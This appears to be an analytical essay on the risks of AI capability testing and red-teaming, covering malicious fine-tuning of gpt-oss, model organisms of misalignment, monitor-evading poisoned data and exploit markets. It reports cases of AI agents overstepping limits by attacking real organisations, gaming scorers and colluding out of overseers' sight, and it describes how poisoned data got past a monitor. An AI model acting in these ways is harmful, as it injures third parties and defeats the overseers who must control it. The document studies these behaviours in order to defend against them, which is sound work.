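GPT-Red helps protect models that OpenAI controls, but a developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch.

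They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little effect on its general ability. They then trained separately for two dangers. For biology they used a web browser and specialist material, and for cybersecurity they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The table compares the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger level in both areas.

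| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on the other three |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse |
| Simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded without hints |

These scores are weak evidence about current models, but the study is still useful for separating hidden abilities from new ones. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the rise in biology scores to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, and some of it to new ability. In METR's terms, the model's earlier failures were mostly spurious ones that an attacker could easily fix.

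Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Rewarding a model for hacking doesn't necessarily make it good at it, at least with this amount of data.

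OpenAI kept the retrained versions private and published only an outline of the method. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the High level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is probably the easiest kind of dangerous model to justify. Anybody could retrain gpt-oss after its release, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models, so someone was going to remove its refusals whatever OpenAI did. A leak of the retrained model would have saved an attacker money and reduced the expertise they needed, but it wouldn't have made anything newly possible. If OpenAI had skipped the test, it would have published the weights without knowing what a retrained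 version could do.

The test could still have been too weak. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and a low score made that easier. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and that an attacker might do better with more data or better tools. They also didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They conclude that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk to what open models already posed. But they warn that developers could use the same reasoning for every release, each adding only a little risk, until open models are very dangerous.

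### Models with bad intentions

Wallace and colleagues trained a model to be more useful to a bad person. Other researchers train models that behave badly themselves. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), the proposal that named these models, compares them to the animals biologists use to study a disease. They are meant for studying misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. At the time, researchers had almost no hard evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. A model that deceives people successfully would also be hard to notice. If researchers build the deception in, they know it's there and can check whether their methods find or remove it.

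Hubinger and colleagues wanted to begin with contrived examples and gradually make them more realistic. In the most contrived case, researchers directly train or instruct a model to deceive, which proves only that it can. In a more realistic case, deception appears during ordinary training that wasn't designed to produce it. The most worrying result would be deception that appears despite the developers' efforts to prevent it. The amount of help a model needs to deceive is then a rough measure of how far models are from deceiving without that help.

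Building these models also had a political purpose. If the dangers are real, companies and governments may have to accept expensive restrictions, and Hubinger and colleagues thought "undeniable evidence" would help persuade them. That purpose rewards frightening results, and one reader of the proposal pointed out that a scary demonstration might be easier to produce than one that helps anyone make a much more capable system safe.

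Critics compare this work to gain-of-function research, and one likened it to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. Defenders usually reply that small, contained models are no threat. A virus can infect a laboratory worker and spread, whereas a model with a tendency to deceive its overseer can't do much if it's incompetent and has no access to anything important.

The reply is convincing for most of the experiments so far, but two parts of the proposal weaken it. Hubinger and colleagues argued that 2023 was the right time to start because models had only just become capable enough to explain why deception would be a good strategy, which means the experiments can't use a model that is too weak. They also planned to demonstrate the parts of an AI takeover separately and then combine them "in an end-to-end demonstration of what could go wrong". A model that can both deceive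 people and tell when they are watching is much closer to the real danger than a model with only one of those abilities.

Contrived experiments are the safest, but another reader thought they reveal little about what models will do when nobody pushes them. Natural failures in capable models would be more informative, but also closer to what everyone wants to avoid. Testing a detector doesn't require a natural failure, because the detector should catch a failure whether it arose by accident or someone induced it for the test.

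Anthropic has produced some results of this practical kind. In a January 2024 experiment, models it had trained to be secretly malicious remained deceptive after safety training. Three months later, researchers showed that a simple method of reading a model's internal activity could detect when such models were about to misbehave. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three models it had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The audit caught all three saboteurs and didn't flag the others. Without the saboteurs, a clean audit result would have been very weak evidence that a model was safe. But these models sabotaged openly, and a subtler one might have passed.

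Anthropic released some of these models in March 2026 as AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that others could test methods for finding those behaviours. The release probably added little danger, because giving a model a hidden behaviour doesn't in itself make it better at building weapons. But it shows that each developer decides whether its "small, contained models" stay contained.

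Researchers can also misjudge the models they make. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models began encouraging users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that experts surveyed before the results were published hadn't expected anything like this. This is a good argument for the research, since a company might otherwise have made the same mistake with a commercial product. It's also a reason to take precautions that don't depend on correctly predicting how a model will turn out.

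### When the data is the dangerous part

A recent Anthropic experiment tests the claim that small models are enough. Developers screen training data to keep out material that could make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while getting past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses. They let it practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts Claude succeeded.

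The researchers describe the game as deliberately one-sided because Claude had access to the monitor it was trying to beat, which an outsider normally wouldn't have. The monitor is also only one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the misaligned models.

The usual reply, that the model was small and stayed in the laboratory, works well for the misaligned model but not for the data used to train it or the automated procedure for writing more. Those are the more important products, since the model was only a way to measure whether the data worked, and the model's small size does not make them harmless. The same data might not affect a large commercial model, and an attacker would also need some way to get it into a developer's training set. These obstacles are substantial, so the immediate risk seems low.

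Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed defenders a possible gap in the monitors and gave them examples that could help close it. They see the experiment as a first step towards safety testing in which more computing power gives more confidence, and they are already applying the approach to other safety questions. It works on any question that somebody can turn into a score. Unfortunately, this makes it just as good at finding failures that nobody has a fix for, which were the hardest to justify looking for in the earlier calculation.

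### Paying for systems and giving them away

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their most dangerous products private, but DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, required finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems as open source, so that anybody could use and modify them. In the competition, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real software written in C and Java. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, explains that the systems had to be fully autonomous.

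The prizes were far larger than those in any jailbreak contest. DARPA (2024) announced that seven semifinalists had won $2 million each. In August 2025 Team Atlanta won the final and $4 million, while Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Representatives of the winners told CyberScoop that they would put most of the money into more research or look for ways to sell their systems, so the competition helped fund the teams' later work as well as the software they had already built.

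In the final, the systems repaired 11 previously unknown flaws in Java programs but none in C programs. An attacker only needs to find a flaw, so a system that is better at finding flaws than repairing them is more useful to attackers than its designers intended. The competition as a whole uncovered 27 confirmed flaws in real projects, according to a summary of a report by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. Two outside organisations verified these flaws and handled their disclosure.

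DARPA later confirmed that all seven finalists' systems were available, and defenders have kept using some of them. OpenSSF reports that one, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. The foundation has set up a group to host and develop the systems, hoping to offer cheap automated tools to open-source maintainers.

Evidence about attackers is much harder to get, because a flaw looks the same whoever found it and criminals have no reason to name their tools. A lack of reported misuse would therefore be only weak evidence that the release was safe. The stronger argument for the release is that flaws like these often meet Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for openness. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the competition, and other groups would probably have built similar tools before long. Open release at least gave the tools to maintainers who couldn't have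 paid for them.

The rules probably helped too. DARPA wanted teams to fix flaws as well as find them, whereas GPT-Red's reward depends on the attack alone. The organisers also set aside $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology at work in critical infrastructure. This was less than 5% of the $30.5 million prize pool, but it rewarded protection in real use rather than a demonstration on stage.

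### Tests as training material

A capability test and a reinforcement learning environment have nearly the same parts: a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. Publishing a test of a dangerous ability could therefore help somebody train a model to have it.

Developers have already used public tests this way. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and on material from three other public sets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, most of them written for students. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation and didn't report the retrained model's scores on the levels used in training, since those scores would no longer have been a meaningful measure of its ability.

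The same study suggests that the danger is limited, or was in 2025. The capture-the-flag challenges barely improved the model, and most of the gain in biology came from other sources. A few hundred puzzles with known answers are a small training set. A large interactive test that can generate new tasks would probably teach a model more, and testers are building such tests because the older ones have become too easy.

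AI agents may make tests easier to reuse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents invented methods of retraining a model, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept working to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using about 2,400 training examples, one agent brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the ten failures in the study. The purpose was to make the model safer, but agents could work in the same way to raise a model's score on a published test of hacking or virology. The paper also considers a form of cheating in which an agent uses the benchmark's own data and hides this from the automated reviewer. A high score on a public test may then show only that a person or an agent trained the model on that test.

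Test designers can respond by keeping some of their questions private. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that nobody could find online. This protects the measurement and keeps those questions out of other people's training data, but it does less to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. OpenAI made most of GPT-Red's training scenarios by taking ordinary tasks, such as searching the web or editing code, and giving an attacker control of one small part. Someone with enough skill and computing power can do the same without seeing a test of dangerous capabilities.

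## Cases in which a demonstration produced a real hazard

Case reports can show that a demonstration created a hazard and which decisions led to it. They can't show how often this happens, because testers rarely write about tests in which nothing went wrong and can't write about accidents they failed to notice.

### The toxic-molecule demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI software to look for new drugs. The software proposes molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those that look toxic. The organisers of a conference invited the company to talk about how its technology might be misused, which its researchers hadn't seriously considered before. To find out, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues,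 2022) reports that the software then generated about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours.

According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, the candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The company never made or tested any of them and withheld the operational details. Finding known weapons suggests that the search worked, but it adds little danger because chemists already knew about them. The new molecules would matter more, but the only evidence that they are toxic is the software's prediction. An attacker who stole the list would still have to work out which predictions were right and then make the substance.

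According to the review, the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect such software, which is dangerous whether or not the molecules on the list would have worked. In Bostrom's terms, the list was a data hazard that the company could keep to itself, but it published the idea of redirecting the software, which was an idea hazard. Urbina and colleagues thought they had crossed a grey moral boundary, and pointed out that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

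An invitation to speak was enough to prompt the company's demonstration, even without a prize, and the researchers later published a paper about it. Other people with similar software could have had the same idea, so the paper probably just spread it sooner. But the researchers could have chosen a less dangerous goal to show that the software was easy to redirect. The organisers of the 2023 hackathon had a similar choice and also picked the more frightening example.

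### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in popular software (Willison, 2026). In each, an agent must turn a reported flaw into a working exploit and retrieve a hidden flag as proof.

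OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several models in July, with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and, unlike GPT-Red, hadn't deliberately trained as an attacker. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company connected the intrusion to its own agents the next day.

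Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. One of the METR employees, Ajeya Cotra, had three years earlier surveyed her colleagues about funding capability tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warned that they couldn't rule out deception in its analysis.

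The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one that some model had already solved.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the days the agents spent attacking another company did not improve their scores.

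### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January, among records its first search had missed. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

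In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted some records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded its surroundings were real, but usually kept going when Anthropic reran the scenario from partway through.

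In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had learned more, and thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

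On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its own test runs. It had given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it too, and had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but called it new and more severe than expected. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic also considered the model's conduct severe.

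These numbers don't give a general rate of dangerous behaviour. According to TechSpot, the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it had searched. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. But Anthropic counted break-ins across many different tests, while AISI counted any serious departure from the rules in a single difficult exercise. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as bad as the first four. This is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, but it is weak evidence about a new test with a more capable model.

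### Did the tests reward success at any cost?

The incidents may have happened because the tests rewarded success regardless of how the agents achieved it, because training had already taught the models to behave this way, because poor containment turned ordinary misbehaviour into a real attack, or because of some combination of the three.

Unsolvable tasks give an agent a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Cheating then has the higher expected score whenever it is more likely to work than an honest attempt. An honest attempt at an impossible task can't succeed, so even a tiny chance of successful cheating gives a higher expected score than working honestly or giving up.

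A tester could change this by awarding r points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Stopping would then be better whenever r is greater than c. But the tester has to know which tasks are impossible. If every claim of impossibility earned 0.2 points, an honest agent would score highest by abandoning any task it had less than a 20% chance of solving.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high or the models had got correct answers to some of these tasks without using the intended flaw, which OpenAI's scorer wouldn't have detected.

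The concentration of messages on unsolved tasks is the best evidence that the tests were partly responsible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised discussions when they had more computing power to reason with. The company had given some agents far more than its commercial products allow, to measure the most they could do. This makes it hard to tell whether the agents misbehaved because their tasks were impossible or because they spent so long on them. A tester could separate these effects by giving all agents the same impossible tasks and time limit, but offering only half of the agents credit for stopping.

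AISI's incident partly supports this explanation. Some of AISI's instructions were wrong, so the agent concluded that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and still misbehaved. At Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, in a test that apparently offered no way to stop.

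Wijk and colleagues report that agents in ExploitGym were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways around it. Over 90% of those active in the discussions during the main attack quickly joined in, although a few refused because they considered it unethical. Unlike a reward in training, an evaluation score doesn't normally change the model, so a model that pursues the score this persistently must have learned to do so earlier.

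### What training had taught the models

OpenAI has the most direct evidence about training. It reviewed the records of a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site didn't let it set one. The agent took control of part of its environment, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI hadn't meant to create impossible tasks, but there were so many tasks that it struggled to make sure the intended method always worked.

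Agents in training also sometimes found unauthorised ways to communicate, and training reinforced this. Total unauthorised communication stayed about the same over the run, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. So the same incentive problem probably occurred twice, first in training tasks that the agents couldn't complete properly and then in the benchmark.

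The evidence is limited because OpenAI searched old records with monitoring software it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so it was looking for behaviour it already knew about. The company says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". To measure the effect, it would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and run the same test, which would be expensive.

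AISI's data allow a different comparison, because seven models attempted the same exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If the exercise alone were responsible, the models should have misbehaved at more similar rates. But a greater willingness to break the rules isn't the only possible explanation for the difference, since some of the other models may have lacked the ability to attempt such an elaborate attack.

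Anthropic's later tests deal better with this problem. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are unlikely to be less capable, so their training probably made them more restrained. However, they may behave differently toward a real target than they did in the simulation.

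Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in Mythos 5's training. The training records contained biased reasoning, but it hadn't become more common as training continued, so the company doubts that its training tasks directly rewarded it. Adding more training in good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the companies trained different models and looked for different behaviours.

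AISI's follow-up makes it harder to explain the attack as an honest mistake about whether the environment was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a safe environment. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not continue its original attack when clearly told that the target was on the public internet. A reminder about the permitted scope made it stop 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three further steps.

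### Containment and monitoring

Better containment would have protected the victims whatever the models had learned. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But the containment failures differed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. He thought the common failure was testing without monitoring.

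OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. Some employees saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

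Removing safeguards also contributed to the incident. In early experiments afterward, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. This suggests that the research model's training hadn't made an attack inevitable. It also shows a risk of elicitation, because some protections that can hide a model's abilities also keep it from misusing them. A tester can remove the filters that block cyber work and still tell the agent whom it mustn't attack. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

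The incidents were also useful because OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws in software that other organisations use. OpenAI reported one flaw to the software's developer two days before the agents first reached the internet in the July incident. Real attackers might eventually have found the same flaws, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open models, to reach similar capabilities soon. But a contained test could have found many of these flaws without breaking into anybody's systems.

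### What the testers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also changing training to reward models that recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

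Anthropic added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and set requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that can block actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the incident as a simulation based on that reasoning. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore useful, but not enough when the reasoning is biased.

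AISI now requires a reason each time it gives agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. Tighter restrictions could make the tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. AISI hopes to avoid this by controlling which parts of the network an agent can reach.

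AISI is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended method. This is difficult for the hardest benchmarks. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, or its first solution may reveal a dangerous new ability, so testers can't simply delete it. They could ask an expert to solve it first, but in a test like ExploitGym they would have to pay somebody to write a working exploit and then keep it secure.

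## How markets for software exploits handle the same incentives

People were trading knowledge of software flaws long before anyone offered money for a jailbreak. Some buyers want to fix a flaw and others want to use it for as long as they can, so the same discovery can make the public safer or less safe depending on who buys it.

### What each buyer pays for

A company that offers a bounty on its own software pays for a report that explains a flaw and shows that it is real. The company pays according to how serious the flaw is and then repairs the software. Once users have installed the repair, the report is of little use to an attacker. Google paid bounties to 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

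Pwn2Own, a hacking contest organised by the security company Trend Micro, pays for working exploits. Contestants have to break into an up-to-date browser, phone or car within a time limit. To collect the prize, they must give the organisers the exploit and an explanation of it, and the organisers pass both to the product's maker. The maker usually has 90 days to release a fix before the organisers publish details. The contest therefore pays people to build something more dangerous than a report, but also makes sure that it soon stops working.

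Brokers and governments also pay for exploits, but they pay for secrecy as well. They mainly want zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws with no publicly released fix, because these can be exploited even in organisations that keep their software up to date. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, though for a much narrower range of flaws. The exploit has to work reliably on real targets, and the seller mustn't tell the vendor about the flaw.

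*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group it calls BUSBY. Turning a usable flaw into a fully functioning exploit took a median of 22 days. Scarcity accounted for more of the price than labour did, and Ablon and Bogart thought any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. A vendor could probably fix most of these flaws from a good report, without anyone spending weeks making a dependable exploit.

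### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google substantially raised the rewards in its main bounty programme for the first time since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. They counted only distinct flaws that Google had confirmed as vulnerabilities.

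They measured people's response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means the number of flaws rises by the same percentage as the payment.

| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
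| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| In the most sensitive systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The approximate figures in the last row follow from other numbers in the study. They imply about six flaws in the most sensitive systems in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. That is a tenfold increase in the monthly rate, but with so few flaws, the true elasticity could be much lower or higher.

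The money seems to have changed what people looked for more than how much they found. The share of flaws in one of the middle tiers fell by about half, which suggests that some researchers moved from those systems to better-paid ones. The overall response to money was weak, as it was in an earlier study of more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, cited in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026).

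To check whether the reward had caused the increase, Wang and colleagues fitted trend lines to the monthly counts on either side of July 2024 and looked for a sudden jump. They found a jump of about 2.3 flaws a month in the most sensitive systems (p = 0.028). For all flaws together, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no jump. When they left out Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty programme in October, the total no longer rose, although the number of high-value flaws still did.

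Two other Google programmes kept their rewards the same, and the number of flaws they received didn't change significantly. But their average payment still rose by 76%, perhaps because the mix of flaws changed. Since average payments can change this much when rewards stay the same, the elasticities are only rough measures of how people respond to a higher offer.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who report things they happen to notice and don't care much about the exact reward, while professionals go where the pay is best. Some of the productive newcomers may have moved from other companies' programmes, which would mean those companies lost some of what Google gained.

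These results are good news for software companies, because the flaws were already in Google's products and a higher reward could only reveal more of them. A jailbreak bounty may also attract skilled people, but some of them will invent new techniques.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Finding a flaw first prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the value of a report depends partly on how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw before another well-meaning person reports it. This probability is similar to q in the earlier cost-benefit calculation, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

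Nobody can observe what attackers know, so researchers count how often two parties independently find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of BUSBY's vulnerabilities other people had discovered and disclosed. The share was less than 1% of a given stockpile within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over all 14 years of data. Exploits survived an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery, though a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would last.

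*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a different dataset, of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in widely used software. Its first version estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities were rediscovered within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). Days later, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes. The revised version gives a rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

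The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. BUSBY looked for flaws it could exploit and keep secret, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, using different methods. The higher rates are probably a better guide to bounties on popular products, where many people are searching the same code at once. Some people in the trade thought RAND had overestimated how long exploits last. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average at closer to one year.

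Neither study directly measures the most worrying case, in which a foreign agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about this case, whereas RAND counted flaws that became public.

Suppose a bounty uncovers 100 flaws, 13 of which other people would have found within a few years. If half of those people would have reported the flaw instead of using it, the bounty has stopped attackers from using six or seven flaws in that time. The other repairs may still help later, and one serious flaw in a popular product can affect millions of people, so the programme could easily be worth its cost. But most of the reports would not prevent an attack during those years, and each would do some harm if it leaked before the repair.

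A low rediscovery rate is also the best argument for stockpiling. If adversaries are unlikely to find a flaw, a government can keep it for spying without exposing its own citizens to much extra risk. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rates may be low because flaws are very hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, fixing one flaw does little to stop an attacker, who can use another. They also give the opposing argument that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw may be too high if the damage would be severe enough.

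These measurements are nearly ten years old, and AI has probably made them too low. If thousands of people ask similar models to search the same code, many of them will find the same flaws. That would make it more useful for defenders to search first, make it more dangerous for governments to keep flaws secret, and leave less time to release a fix.

### Copycats, false patches and worthless reports

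In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had run his own harmless code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, by exploiting how they downloaded software components. He had the companies' permission, through public bounty programmes or private agreements, and earned more than $130,000. Within days, people were uploading imitations to the public libraries where programmers get their components. Sonatype, a company that monitors those libraries, counted hundreds at first and thousands by early March.

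Many of the imitators seem to have wanted bounties too. Birsan had shown that a single technique could earn rewards from many companies, and those that hadn't yet protected themselves might still pay. But Sonatype also found packages that tried to steal data, and the many harmless copies made the malicious ones harder to find. Birsan's work uncovered a real weakness and led many companies to fix it. The harm came from publishing a reusable method before most of the vulnerable companies had fixed the weakness. Contest organisers who let people score repeatedly with one attack create a similar incentive, although they can keep the winning entries private.

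In the second failure, the reward was a conference paper rather than a bounty. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a vulnerability into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They sent volunteer maintainers a few flawed patches under false names, and said that they had stepped in before anyone could add the code. A leading security conference accepted their paper on the experiment.

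In April 2021, after the same group had sent more poor patches as part of another project, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches. Most were fine, and a later review by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the deliberately flawed ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. Unlike bounty hunters, they had created the flaws they reported, without asking the people whose work they were testing. The university's ethics board had decided that the study didn't count as research on human subjects, but as with the 2023 hackathon, the board's decision was little evidence of the risk to anyone outside the study.

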